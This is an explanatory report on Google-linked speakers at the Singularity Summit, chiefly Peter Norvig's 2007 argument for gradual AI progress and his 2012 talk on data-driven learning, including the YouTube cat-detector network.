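# Google speakers at the Singularity Summit: Peter Norvig and industry views of AI

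## The Singularity Summit and its speakers from Google

The Singularity Summit was a conference on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people, held every year from 2006 to 2012 in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York. According to *Singularity Summit*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its founders were the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and MIRI itself, a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. The "Singularity" is a supposed future time when machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to predict.

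The first Summit was a free one-day event at Stanford University in May 2006. It filled more than 1,800 seats and left another 1,000 people on the waiting list, according to a post quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. In 2007 the organisers moved it to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco and charged $50. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the audience at about 600. By 2009 a weekend ticket in New York cost $498, and Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, reported more than 800 people there. MIRI also gives the usual attendance as over 800. The free first year seems to have drawn the largest crowd.

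Each Summit had about 25 speakers, and many talks had little to do with computers. Topics included personal genomics, wound healing in mice, the future of energy and the intelligence of parrots. In 2010 the organisers shifted the emphasis to neuroscience and the enhancement of human minds, which they regarded as another route to the Singularity.

### What the speakers meant by the Singularity

People at the Summit used the word "singularity" for several different ideas, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these ideas into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one, and he explained them to the Summit audience that September.

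The school of *Accelerating Change* holds that people intuitively expect the coming decades to bring about as much change as the past ones did, but that change speeds up because new technology helps produce more technology. The strong form of the claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can forecast fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive. Kurzweil was the best-known advocate. The announcement of the first Summit, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, quotes his forecast that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029. A machine passes that test if a judge cannot tell its side of a written conversation from a person's. As of 2026, the date looks late.

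The *Event Horizon* school goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a world containing something smarter would differ in kind from ours. Vinge's strong claim is that nobody can predict such a world. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves could be predicted only by someone who played at its level. Vinge still predicted when the horizon would come. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006) quotes his 1993 forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", but no machine fitted that description in 2023.

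Yudkowsky belonged to the third school, the *Intelligence Explosion*, an idea he traces to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop, in which a machine able to design better machines would design one even better at designing machines. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, much as each splitting atom in a nuclear chain reaction splits more than one other. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors, which are far faster than neurons. Bailey reports that Yudkowsky told the audience a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

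The end point of such a process is superintelligence, a system far more capable than people across most intellectual tasks. The printed programme of 2006 defined it slightly more strictly, as an intellect that tremendously eclipses the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills. The first Summit already covered how quickly a machine might get there from roughly human level. In the announcement, Kurzweil asked whether the "takeoff" would be soft (gradual) or hard (rapid). The strong form of the Intelligence Explosion implies a hard takeoff.

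Yudkowsky mainly argued that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 contradicts Vinge, who held that nothing beyond the arrival of smarter minds is predictable. It also contradicts Good's loop, because smarter designers would push progress off the old curve. In 2007, Peter Norvig of Google offered evidence that progress is not speeding up in general. This counts against Accelerating Change, but much less against the Intelligence Explosion, which concerns what would happen after a certain kind of machine existed and does not depend on any particular trend beforehand.

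Researchers have since developed Good's idea in more detail than the other two. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* splits the single loop into three: AI that improves AI software, AI that improves chip designs and AI that expands chip production. It predicts that the software loop will close first, since training a new model takes far less time than building a factory. A takeoff could then be fast in software but slow in everything that needs new buildings, a possibility that the choice between a hard and a soft takeoff leaves out.

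The terms *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, and *friendly AI* also came up constantly. Speakers used AGI to mean a system able to do most of the intellectual work a person can do, unlike Deep Blue, which could beat the world champion at chess and do nothing else. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for people, and securing it was the Singularity Institute's chief purpose. Yudkowsky did not think a list of approved values would be enough. He asked the 2007 audience to imagine which values the ancient Greeks would have built into their machines. Bailey reports him arguing that such machines would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights.

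### Who worked at Google

Peter Norvig came to these debates from a career in building and teaching AI. By his own account, he took a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley in 1985, worked at Sun Microsystems and two smaller software companies, and in 1998 became chief of the Computational Sciences division at NASA's Ames Research Center. There he contributed to the official report on the 1999 loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft. He moved to Google in 2001, where he ran search quality and machine learning (getting programs to improve at a task from examples instead of hand-written rules) before becoming director of research. Outside the company he was probably best known for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook in the field, which he wrote with Stuart Russell of Berkeley. It first appeared in 1995 and had reached its third edition by the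 time of his second Summit talk.

Norvig spoke twice, in 2007 on the history and future of technological change and in 2012 on learning from large amounts of data. He appears to have been the only speaker in the Summit's seven years who worked for Google at the time. The 2006 announcement gives an affiliation or profession for every speaker it names, and none is at Google. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) lists seventeen confirmed speakers, and Norvig is the only one from Google. The evidence for the later years is weaker because MIRI's list of talks mostly omits employers, but nobody else on it is known to have worked for Google when they spoke.

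Google had other ties to the event. The Singularity Institute (2009) described Singularity University, a teaching venture co-founded by Kurzweil that later helped to produce the Summit, as "backed by Google and NASA". An article reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Circa 2012* describes an audience of engineers from Google and IBM, hedge fund analysts and defence contractors at the last Summit. But only one Google researcher spoke, and it would be a stretch to treat his opinions as the company's. IBM's Sam Adams, Dharmendra Modha and David Ferrucci and Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, also gave talks between 2007 and 2011.

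Google's presence at the summit looks much larger if we include speakers the company hired later. The most relevant to this report are Sebastian Thrun, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Kurzweil. Marcus Hutter, Dileep George and Christopher Olah, who spoke in 2009, 2011 and 2012 respectively, also later worked at Google or at DeepMind, the AI company it bought.

### The talks by people who joined Google later

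Thrun spoke at the first Summit in 2006, a year before he joined Google, where he later led the driverless car project. He was then director of Stanford's AI laboratory, and the organisers had asked him where AI stood compared with human skill, in light of the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars run by the US Defense Department's research agency. He answered mostly by describing Stanley, the car with which his team had won the race the previous October.

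The best car in the 2004 race covered 7.3 miles, but in 2005 Stanley finished the 132-mile desert course in under seven hours, within the ten-hour limit. The teams received the route only two hours before the start. According to an attendee writing on Daily Kos, Thrun joked that his team loaded the map in 30 seconds and spent the rest of the time drinking beer. He also pointed out that the next three cars had finished close behind, and called the result "a victory for the field". In the abstract for another talk on the race, *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*, Thrun credits machine learning and probabilistic modelling, which the car used to interpret its sensor data. The team had never seen the road, so it could not have written rules in advance for every rock and shadow.

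Thrun said little about the Singularity itself. The blogger at Science and Reason, who attended, took Stanley to be his example of the current state of the art and ranked him among the most rigorous speakers of the day. Thrun did forecast reliable robot driving in cities by 2010 and a majority of all miles driven autonomously by 2030, according to CNNMoney's *Readying a radical business plan* (2006). The first forecast was wrong by about a decade, since Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in Phoenix only in 2020. The deadline for the second is a few years away, but people still drive the great majority of miles. The increase from 7 miles to 132 in a single year was real progress, but it was a poor guide to how long the remaining problems would take to solve.

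Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Summit in August 2010, shortly before they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in January 2014, as Edge's *Demis Hassabis* records, and both men joined Google with it. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer before he took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. It was still awkward for a scientist to admit to working on AGI. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes him starting a sentence about different approaches to building AGI and stalling before he could name it.

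Hassabis had explained his approach two days earlier, in an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He said it would be crazy to ignore the brain when trying to build AGI, but that it could be copied at more than one level. IBM's SyNAPSE project and the Blue Brain project in Switzerland were trying to reproduce its hardware, neuron by neuron and synapse by synapse, a method he thought was at least 50 years from producing AGI. He proposed to find the algorithms, or step-by-step methods, that the brain uses to solve problems, and then implement them in whatever way suited silicon. He singled out the problem of getting from perception to concepts. Existing machine learning could process an image, but it had no good way to get from that to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is or how heavy an object is likely to be.

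Estimates at the same conference varied enormously. *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), the organisers' announcement, describes the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski as believing that people were ten years away from being able to upload their minds to a computer. Sixteen years on, nobody has done so, and Hassabis's scepticism about copying the brain's hardware looks well founded. The gap between perception and concepts has largely closed. Current systems can identify the city in a photograph and roughly estimate the weight of the objects in it. Neuroscience may not deserve the credit, because much of the gain came from training large networks, only loosely based on the brain, on enormous amounts of text and images. Hassabis, who now runs Google DeepMind, no longer hesitates over the vocabulary. In a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business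 (2026), he predicted that people will look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity".

Legg took up a problem that any forecast of AGI runs into, which is how to tell whether machines are getting more intelligent in general or only better at particular tasks. He had worked on it for years with Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, defined intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the definition into a formula:

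Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning any situation a computer program could generate in which the agent acts and receives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The sum runs over all such environments. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a form of Occam's razor that gives simpler environments more weight, with each additional bit of complexity halving the weight. An agent that excels only at chess gets a low score because chess is one term among infinitely many.

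No general procedure can calculate K, so the formula cannot serve as a test as it stands. In 2010 Legg presented a practical substitute, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, which runs a program through more than a thousand environments and scores it automatically. The fullest account of the talk, Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), calls it the most interesting of the Summit but raises doubts about the choice of environments. Legg had not specified the set, saying that a description would take 50 pages, and he had demonstrated the test on one particular program, Monte-Carlo AIXI, so the environments might be the kind that this program handles well. Legg replied that different subsets of the environments gave roughly similar results, and that a person who tried a small sample found some easy, some very hard and some impossible to understand.

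Those replies help less than they seem to, because subsets drawn from one biased collection would also agree with each other. The choice of programming language also matters under this weighting, since the shortest programs dominate the score and a short program in one language can be a long one in another. Bayesian Investor hoped for yearly scores that would show when machines were likely to overtake people, and worried that someone might instead use the test to breed ever more capable programs without regard for whether they were friendly. Neither has happened on any scale. Developers mostly track progress with collections of specific tasks, and how far these measure general intelligence is still an open question.

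Kurzweil spoke at all seven Summits (by video link in 2007) and joined Google as a director of engineering in December 2012, two months after the last one. His final talk had the same title as his book *How to Create a Mind*, published in November 2012. He explained the book's theory in a Fortune interview, *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013). According to Kurzweil, the neocortex, the outer layer that makes up about 80 per cent of the human brain, consists of some 300 million copies of one module, each with roughly 100 neurons. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, and a person's own thoughts build the modules into a hierarchy. Kurzweil held that all the modules run the same algorithm, and acknowledged that this went against much of neuroscience, which assigns different algorithms to different regions.

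If he is right, an engineer who wants to build a mind must discover one mechanism and copy it many times, which looks far more manageable than studying every region separately. The neural networks of the 2020s lend the idea some indirect support. Engineers build them by stacking many copies of one kind of layer, and much the same design learns to handle text, pictures and sound. But these layers are not models of cortical modules. Their success suggests that a single learning method can accomplish a great deal, but it doesn't show whether the brain uses one.

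## Norvig in 2007: why he expected gradual progress

Norvig opened the second day of the 2007 Summit, Sunday 9 September, with a talk called "The History and Future of Technological Change". He argued that machine intelligence would improve in small steps, as other technologies do, and that people would recognise AGI only in hindsight. MIRI lists a recording and a transcript. The details come from three reports by people who heard him: Bailey's article, *Google co-evolving with the Web* (Farber, 2007), and the Singularity News blog post *Google and Continuous Improvement*, which follows the talk most closely.

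He began with the predictions he made at work, such as that a change would improve a product by 1 or 2 per cent. Predictions about AGI concerned improvements of 100 per cent "or greater", and some people expected it within ten years while others did not expect it for another hundred. Two optimists at the Summit gave deadlines that have since passed without AGI. Peter Voss, founder of Adaptive A.I., told the audience that AI would "almost certainly" arrive in less than ten years, and Ben Goertzel, who ran a small AGI company called Novamente, titled his talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try".

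Small steps can still add up quickly. Seventy improvements of 1 per cent double a system's performance, and a team that made one a week would achieve that in 16 months. Norvig's claim was about the size of the steps, and he does not seem to have said how fast they would come.

He then turned to failed forecasts. His example, as Bailey describes it, came from *The Songs of Distant Earth*, Arthur C. Clarke's 1986 novel set about 1,500 years in the future. The sun is about to explode, and humanity must decide which books to scan and send away in starships, because the archive holds only a few billion pages. Only one person can search it at a time, and an answer takes tens of seconds. Norvig pointed out that only twenty years after the novel appeared, Google stored tens of billions of pages and answered tens of thousands of people at once in tenths of a second. That is roughly a million times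 as many answers per second as Clarke's library could give.

The Clarke example shows that forecasts of technology are unreliable, but it is an odd choice for a talk about gradual progress. Clarke underestimated progress, which is the mistake Kurzweil accuses most people of making.

### Growth that does not accelerate

Norvig's main evidence against acceleration was economic. According to Bailey, he said that global GDP had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century and showed no sign of speeding up. Farber reports the same argument about the United States, with the world as a second case. Growth of 1.6 per cent a year is exponential, but each doubling of output takes the same time, about 44 years. If growth were accelerating, each doubling would take less time than the one before.

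The 1.6 per cent must be growth in output per person. The world's population almost quadrupled during the twentieth century, so if total output had grown only 4.9-fold, the average person in 2000 would have been only about a quarter richer than in 1900, which is false. Adding population growth of about 1.3 per cent a year gives total growth of about 3 per cent and a doubling time of about 24 years. The error, whether Norvig's or Bailey's, hardly affects the argument, which depends on whether the growth rate is rising, not on how high it is.

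These numbers are far from Kurzweil's. He told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that when people say a technology is a hundred years away, they are assuming today's rate of progress, and that a hundred years of progress at that rate would really take 25. An economy growing at 1.6 per cent a year also compresses a century of progress, but only to about 60 years. Adding 1.6 per cent of today's output a hundred times would make the economy 2.6 times as large, and compound growth reaches that size in about 60 years. Fitting a century into 25 years requires a growth rate r for which (1 + r)^25 = 1 + 100r, or about 10 per cent a year.

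Norvig said life expectancy had also risen without accelerating. Kurzweil was predicting at the time that within about 15 years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Life expectancy in the United States was about 78 in 2007 and about 79 in 2024.

Kurzweil replied in Bailey's article that his projections of accelerating progress were generally about information technology. This concedes a good deal, since most of the economy is not information technology. He also objected there that GDP figures leave out how much better products have become. Bailey illustrates this with an Apple II, which cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money, and a new iMac, which cost $1,149 and could do vastly more.

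The second reply has some merit, although American statisticians have adjusted computer prices for quality since the 1980s. But quality improvements missing from the official figures can hide an acceleration only if the amount they miss each year is growing. If the figures miss one percentage point of real improvement every year, true growth is 2.6 per cent instead of 1.6, but it is just as steady.

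The longer historical record is a bigger problem for Norvig's view. The economist Robin Hanson described that record nine months later in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). Hanson agreed with Norvig about the recent past, saying that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 and that no single technology affected it much. He thought this was to be expected in a system with so many parts, because even a very large gain in one part does little for the whole. For example, a personal computer's power for its price doubled every couple of years, but the person typing on it barely noticed.

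Over several thousand years, though, economic growth has accelerated in jumps. While most people farmed, world output doubled about every 900 years. After the Industrial Revolution it doubled about every 15 years, 60 times as fast, which corresponds to total growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Hanson finds an earlier jump in the growth rate, of about 250-fold, when farming replaced hunting and gathering. If a third jump were of similar size, dividing 15 years by 60 or 250 gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own estimate is shorter, at a week to a month. He thought the most likely cause was machines able to do most human mental work, because human time and attention are scarce everywhere in the economy.

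If Hanson is right, a century of steady growth is weak evidence of what comes next. In the farming era, output grew by about 8 per cent in a typical century. A scholar in 1500 with perfect records would have found steady growth and no hint of the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson has only two transitions to generalise from, and he admits that the evidence becomes more speculative the further back one looks. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* reports that GDP per person in the most advanced economies has grown about 2 per cent a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, but that growth rates rose greatly over the past 10,000 years and even over the past 300.

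Economic growth since 2007 has fit Norvig's expectation of gradual progress. World output grew by roughly 3 per cent in 2025, or about 2 per cent per person, so neither smartphones nor language models have visibly changed the rate. Under Hanson's theory, though, the rate would not visibly change until machines could take over a very large share of the work people do.

### "A period, not a point"

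Norvig then coined terms modelled on "artificial general intelligence": artificial general space exploration, artificial general materials science and artificial general culture. Materials scientists make better alloys and plastics every year, but nobody is waiting for materials science to become general. According to *Google and Continuous Improvement*, he expected continuous innovation in all these fields to produce more advanced capabilities, with no "rapture" or "big bang".

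The comparison works only if intelligence is like those fields in the relevant way, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion implies that it isn't. A machine that is better at AI research might well design its successor, which a better alloy cannot do. Norvig could answer that other technologies also feed back into themselves. Materials scientists use computers made with better materials than before, yet no explosion has followed, presumably because the remaining problems get harder. The analogy doesn't show whether that would still hold once machines did the research.

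In this part of the talk Norvig also said that "the Singularity is a period, not a point". He almost certainly took the phrase from Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, whose opening talk the previous day was titled "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) puts Brooks's talk at 9.50 on Saturday morning, and on Sunday he asked Norvig a question.

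Brooks and Norvig meant slightly different things by it. Brooks complained that Hollywood takes today's world and adds one new thing, and goatchurch (2007), in *The Panasonic Professor*, quotes him insisting that the world will be very different before AGI arrives. Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, recalls that he compared people today to the Parisians who saw the first hot-air balloons and had no grounds for speculating about aircraft noise. Brooks thought that by the time of AGI, many people might have brain implants, and there might be no clear line between "us" and the machines. Norvig made the simpler point that no single date would stand out, and people would look back one day and see how much had changed. In a recent interview for Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Peter Norvig Discusses*, he still rejected a hard takeoff.

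Brooks was also much more comfortable than Norvig with exponential curves. He noted that a robot cart had crossed 20 metres in six hours in 1978 and that Stanley had driven the whole Grand Challenge course in about the same time in 2005, so the distance had doubled every two years. Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, also records his formula for the iPod, in which $400 would buy 10 gigabytes of storage in 2003 and the amount would double every year. The formula gives 160 gigabytes for 2007, which was the capacity of the largest iPod that Apple had launched that week. It gives 10,240 gigabytes for 2013, which Brooks said would be enough for the contents of the Library of Congress. The largest iPod on sale in 2013 still held 160 gigabytes, because streaming had left little reason to build a bigger one. This mismatch supports Norvig's caution about forecasts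 better than his own example from Clarke does.

### The search for papers "unlike previous" work

To see whether AI was close to a breakthrough, Norvig had searched Google Scholar for the terms "AI" and "unlike previous", a phrase researchers use to claim that their method does something new. He found such claims from 1968 to 2007 and could not tell the early ones from the late ones. He took this as a sign that the field was not on the verge of a major discovery.

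The search supports the more modest conclusion that one more announcement is weak evidence that AGI is near, if researchers have been announcing novelties in the same terms for forty years and AGI has not followed. That was a fair warning to an audience that had heard from Voss and Goertzel. But the sameness of the announcements is equally weak evidence that AGI is far away. By Bayes' rule, this pattern of papers should change the odds that a breakthrough is near only if the pattern is more likely in one case than in the other. Researchers have to claim novelty to get published in good decades and bad ones, so the pattern is about equally likely whether or not a breakthrough is near, and the odds barely change.

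The search also treats all papers alike. A paper that improves a program by 1 per cent can contain the same two words as one that transforms the field. Important work also often looks minor when it appears. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, as a method for machine translation, and nobody could have predicted it by looking for novelty claims in the papers of 2007.

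### Six requirements for AGI

Norvig finished with a list of what an AGI would need. The reports give six items but only one of his examples, about faces.

The first was probabilistic first-order logic. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects and the relations between them, such as "everyone who borrows a book returns it". This rule covers every borrower and book, including ones new to the system, but a single unreturned book makes it false. A probabilistic version can instead give a 95 per cent chance that a borrower returns a book, and a lower chance for someone with three overdue. It combines logic and probability, two traditions that had often competed. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, Norvig recalled that AI was moving from logic to probability around 1990, and called uncertainty the main enemy in AI, as complexity is in software engineering.

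Hierarchical representation and problem solving came next. Farber gives Norvig's example of a vision system that goes from pixels to lines to faces to people in a crowd. Each level works with the results of the one below, so a program that can already find faces can count a crowd without going back to the pixels. Plans also have levels, as when a cook chooses the dishes before deciding when to chop the onions.

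The third requirement was that the system learn both the rules and the levels from examples, without anyone telling it that borrowers usually return books or that lines are useful for finding faces.

That would require lots of data, the fourth item. Norvig gave a good illustration, though for a different purpose, in *Q&A* (Greene, 2007), an interview with *Technology Review* that December. People who search for "York" do not want results about New York, while "Vegas" and "Las Vegas" mean the same city, and only some people who type "Jersey" mean New Jersey. No simple rule of grammar covers all three cases, so a program needs data on how people use each of a great many names.

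The system would also have to work online, meaning it would keep learning as new information arrived instead of learning once and stopping. Google's search index had gone through a similar change. When Norvig joined, the company updated it once a month, but by 2007 users expected to find breaking news within minutes.

The last requirement was efficiency. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, and each additional fact doubles that number, so a program that checked every combination would soon be too slow to be useful.

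A contributor to *Interesting Peter Norvig interview*, a 2010 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, recalled that Norvig had singled out two components in the talk, probabilistic relational learning and hierarchical modelling. Researchers were already working on everything on the list in 2007 and could improve each item step by step, which fits his expectation of gradual progress but does not guarantee it. If AGI needs all six components, a system with five might fall far short, and progress could look quite sudden when the sixth arrived. Norvig reviewed the list again at the 2012 Summit.

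### Google and AGI in 2007

In the question period, Brooks asked whether any emergent property of Google's huge systems had surprised the company. An emergent property is behaviour that arises from many simple parts without anyone designing it. Norvig said that everyone had been surprised at "how game theoretic it is". Google had copied the web and assumed that its index would reflect what was there. Instead, website owners changed their pages to rank higher, Google changed its methods in response, and the owners adapted again. Farber quotes Norvig as saying, "Now we understand that we are in co-evolution." Norvig also mentioned unexpected behaviour in how network switches balanced their bandwidth.

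Google's surprises came from network traffic and from people reacting to a machine, not from any sign of a mind emerging in its data centres. Corwin reports that Brooks had already dismissed that idea on Saturday, when he thought an accidental AI about as plausible as accidentally building a 747 in the back yard.

There was also a rumour that Google was building an AGI on purpose, in secret. Its co-founder Larry Page had encouraged the rumour by saying that the ultimate search engine "would understand everything in the world". Goertzel looked into it when he gave a talk at the company in May 2007, and described the visit in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (Goertzel, 2007).

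Norvig introduced him with a joke, which Goertzel paraphrases from memory. Page had asked whether Google shouldn't be doing something about "strong AI", so Norvig went back to his desk and opened the project planning software. He had to modify it because it did not go far enough into the future, then entered "human-level intelligence" for 2030. Within an hour somebody had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

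Goertzel took the date half seriously. If he was right to, Norvig's timeline was close to that of Kurzweil, who expected AI before 2030. The two men disagreed about whether the change would look like a break with the past.

Goertzel found no sign of a serious AGI project at Google. Norvig told him he saw himself as building useful tools that would speed up the work of future AGI researchers, along with everyone else's. In the interview with Greene, Google also seems busy with narrower work. Norvig oversaw about 100 computer scientists, whose projects ranged from medical records to machine translation. Most of Google's language work dealt with words and phrases rather than whole sentences, and Norvig saw no great advance in letting users type "What is the capital of France?" when "capital of France" gave equally good results.

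Goertzel thought Google's culture would keep it from building AGI even if it tried. Google hired great coders and relied on masses of data, but he considered AGI "a deep conceptual problem" that required understanding cognition. A friend who had interviewed there expected Google to produce "some cute toolbox" of smart algorithms and raw data, interesting but far from AGI. Goertzel predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, it would buy it rather than build it.

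In 2014 Google did buy DeepMind, a company founded to build AGI. Goertzel's diagnosis has held up less well than his prediction. Large language models, the most general AI systems so far, came from the combination he dismissed, good engineering and enormous amounts of data. They also use a design that Google researchers invented.

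## Norvig in 2012: what had changed in five years

Norvig returned to the Summit in October 2012 with a talk called "Channeling the Flood of Data", the last 2012 entry on MIRI's list. Most of his evidence came from Google's work on vision, speech and translation. He had built the company's teams in all three fields, according to *Peter Norvig*, an interview by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), so he was not a neutral judge of that work.

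Norvig began with the six requirements for AGI he had given in 2007. He dropped probabilistic first-order logic from the list and judged the other five wholly or partly met: hierarchical representation, learning from examples, lots of data, online learning and efficiency.

No system in 2012 came anywhere near AGI, although that assessment makes it sound close. The list sets no thresholds, so "partly met" can mean almost any amount of progress. For example, a program that learns one level of a hierarchy and a program that learns a hundred both partly meet the second requirement. The list may also have left out something important.

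Dropping the logic looks right in hindsight. Today's language models have no separate logic component, yet they handle rules that usually hold, such as borrowers returning their books, well. Online learning has made the least progress of the five. Most current models still stop learning after one long training run and have to look up later news.

Norvig had long treated data as central to progress in AI. In the abstract of UBC's *Distinguished Lecture* (2010), he wrote that modelling language from data is hopeless with few examples, but that somewhere in the millions or billions "the hopeless suddenly becomes effective". This is somewhat at odds with his telling the 2007 audience to expect small steps, because a steady increase in data can produce a sudden increase in ability if the ability has a threshold.

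### A network that learned to detect cats

His best-known example was a neural network that had learned to detect faces and cats from YouTube. A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons by analogy with the brain, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. Training gradually changes the weights to reduce some measure of error. In supervised learning, people label each example "cat" or "no cat", and the error is the gap between the network's answer and the label. Unsupervised learning has no labels, so the designers need another measure of error.

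Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used the error in rebuilding a picture. Their network was an autoencoder, which turns an image into a code and then tries to reconstruct the image from that code. Training minimised this quantity:

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) )

Here xᵢ is an image, W₁ holds the weights that encode it and W₂ the weights that decode it. The first term measures the difference between the reconstruction and the original. The second adds up the activity of groups of units. Hⱼ selects the units in group j, λ (set at 0.1) controls how much this activity counts, and ε is a small constant. Because the second term penalizes activity, the total is lowest when each image activates only a few groups, and units that respond to similar things end up grouped together.

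The network performed three operations and repeated the sequence three times, which made nine layers:

1. Each filtering unit looked at a patch of 18 by 18 pixels and responded to some pattern in it, such as an edge.
2. Each pooling unit combined a 5-by-5 block of neighbouring filtering units by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Its response therefore changed little if the pattern moved slightly.
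3. A normalising step subtracted the average activity nearby and divided by its typical size, which evened out differences in contrast.

The second round did the same to the output of the first, so its units covered more of the picture and responded to combinations of patterns. Norvig had described such a hierarchy in 2007, from pixels to lines to faces. In this case the designers chose the number of levels but didn't specify what any of them should detect.

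The training data consisted of one 200-by-200-pixel colour frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had a billion weights, about a hundred times as many as the other large networks that Le and colleagues cite, although they estimate that the human visual cortex is a million times larger than their network. Each copy of the network ran on 169 machines. Five copies trained at once on different parts of the data, sending their changes to central servers and fetching updated weights without waiting for one another. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

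The researchers then searched the network for a neuron that detected faces. They had 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds and counted how often the rule "above the threshold means a face" gave the right answer. They ran the same search for human bodies and cats.

| Percentage of test images classified correctly | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
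|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

Le and colleagues did use labels at the end, to pick the neuron and the threshold. Picking the best of many neurons on the same images used to score it also inflates the score. But the same search in the untrained network reached only 67.0 per cent for faces, so the selection explains little of the result. In a more telling control, they used a standard program to remove every training image in which it could find a face, and trained the network again. The best neuron's score fell to 72.5 per cent, slightly below that of the best simple filter, so the original network had evidently learned about faces by seeing them.

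It was interesting that it had learned anything about cats at all, but it was a poor cat detector. It was wrong about one image in four, while a program that always answered "no cat" would have been wrong about one in three.

The researchers then used the trained weights as the starting point for supervised training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the version with 22,000 categories, the network named the right category for 15.8 per cent of images, against 9.3 per cent for the best earlier system. The same network scored 13.6 per cent when it started from random weights. About two-thirds of the 6.5-point gain therefore came from training a very large network on labels, and only a third from the unlabelled images. The unlabelled images mattered more on a version with 10,000 categories, where the network scored 19.2 per cent with them and 16.1 per cent without them,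 against an earlier record of 16.7 per cent.

Norvig told the Summit about two limits of this work. It dealt with still images, so even a network trained on YouTube learned nothing about how cats move. It also had trouble with deformable objects such as jellyfish. A face has two eyes above a nose from almost any angle, but a jellyfish has no fixed arrangement of parts. Le and colleagues tested their face neuron by shifting, enlarging and rotating faces, which are much milder changes than those in a jellyfish's shape. Current systems no longer have either limit, since they recognise jellyfish easily and can generate convincing video of them swimming.

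### Labels win, for a while

That same autumn, a supervised network overtook the cat detector. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a network of 60 million weights, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its error rate, the share of test images for which none of its five best guesses was right, was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The winning error rates had been about 28 per cent in 2010 and about 26 per cent in 2011.

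The Toronto group also reported getting 32.6 per cent right on the 10,000-category version of ImageNet, against 19.2 per cent for the Google network. Their network had a small fraction as many weights as Google's and used no unlabelled images. They ran it on two graphics cards made for video games for less than a week.

The error rate fell by two points one year and more than ten the next, which is hard to call a small step. Norvig himself later wrote of "a sudden increase in the abilities of computer vision systems" in the abstract of a 2018 talk that the technology publisher O'Reilly hosts, though he dated it to 2011. Although the results jumped, one can still defend his gradual view, because the ideas behind the winning network went back to the 1980s, and faster chips and more labelled photographs had been arriving for years.

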